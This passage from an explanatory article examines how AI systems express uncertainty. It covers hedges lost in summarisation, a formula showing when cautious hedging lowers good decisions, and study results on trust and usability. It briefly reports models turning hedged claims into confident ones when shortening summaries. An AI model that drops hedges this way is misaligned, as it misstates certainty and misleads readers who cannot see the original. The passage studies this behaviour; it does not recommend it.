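1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The lower actual figure suggests that some sentences lose their hedges easily while others keep them. Instructions to preserve certainty reduced the changes but did not eliminate them. The five models were small or fairly old, so stronger ones may do better.

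If someone asks an AI to shorten the summary of the memo, "A critical article may have prompted the cancellation" could become "The manager cancelled because of a critical article." Without the original summary, a reader will not know that the claim was hedged.

### The costs of caution

Caution costs most when the system is usually right. To see this, suppose a good decision means accepting a correct claim or questioning a wrong one. If a is the share of claims that are correct, then

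share of good decisions = a × (share of correct claims accepted) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong claims questioned)

In the puzzle experiment, where a was about 0.36, people made good decisions about 56% of the time with precise descriptions and 54% when the model's own hedges were added, so the poorly placed hedges made little overall difference. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted moves at the same rates, the figures would have been 75% without the hedges and 59% with them. People might accept more moves from a better system, but the calculation shows why a developer can't assume that adding hedges to an accurate describer is harmless.

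Even showing real disagreement among models can lead people to ignore correct information. One participant in Chen and colleagues' study doubted a correct detail about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

Frequent hedges can also make people less willing to use a system. In the 2023 experiment, willingness to use the AI was 3.25 out of 5 among people who saw plain answers and 2.91 among those who saw first-person hedges. Impersonal hedges did not have this effect, but they also did less to prevent mistakes.

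Marking uncertainty also makes descriptions longer, which matters to people who hear them read aloud in order. Thirteen of the 15 participants in Chen and colleagues' study found a list of nine descriptions too much to process. Most preferred a short summary of where the descriptions agreed and disagreed.

Steyvers and colleagues found that readers had more confidence in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, but were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Giving a reason such as "judging by her height against the desk" might therefore make readers more confident that the woman is sitting even if the reason is poor evidence, especially if they know nothing about the desk.
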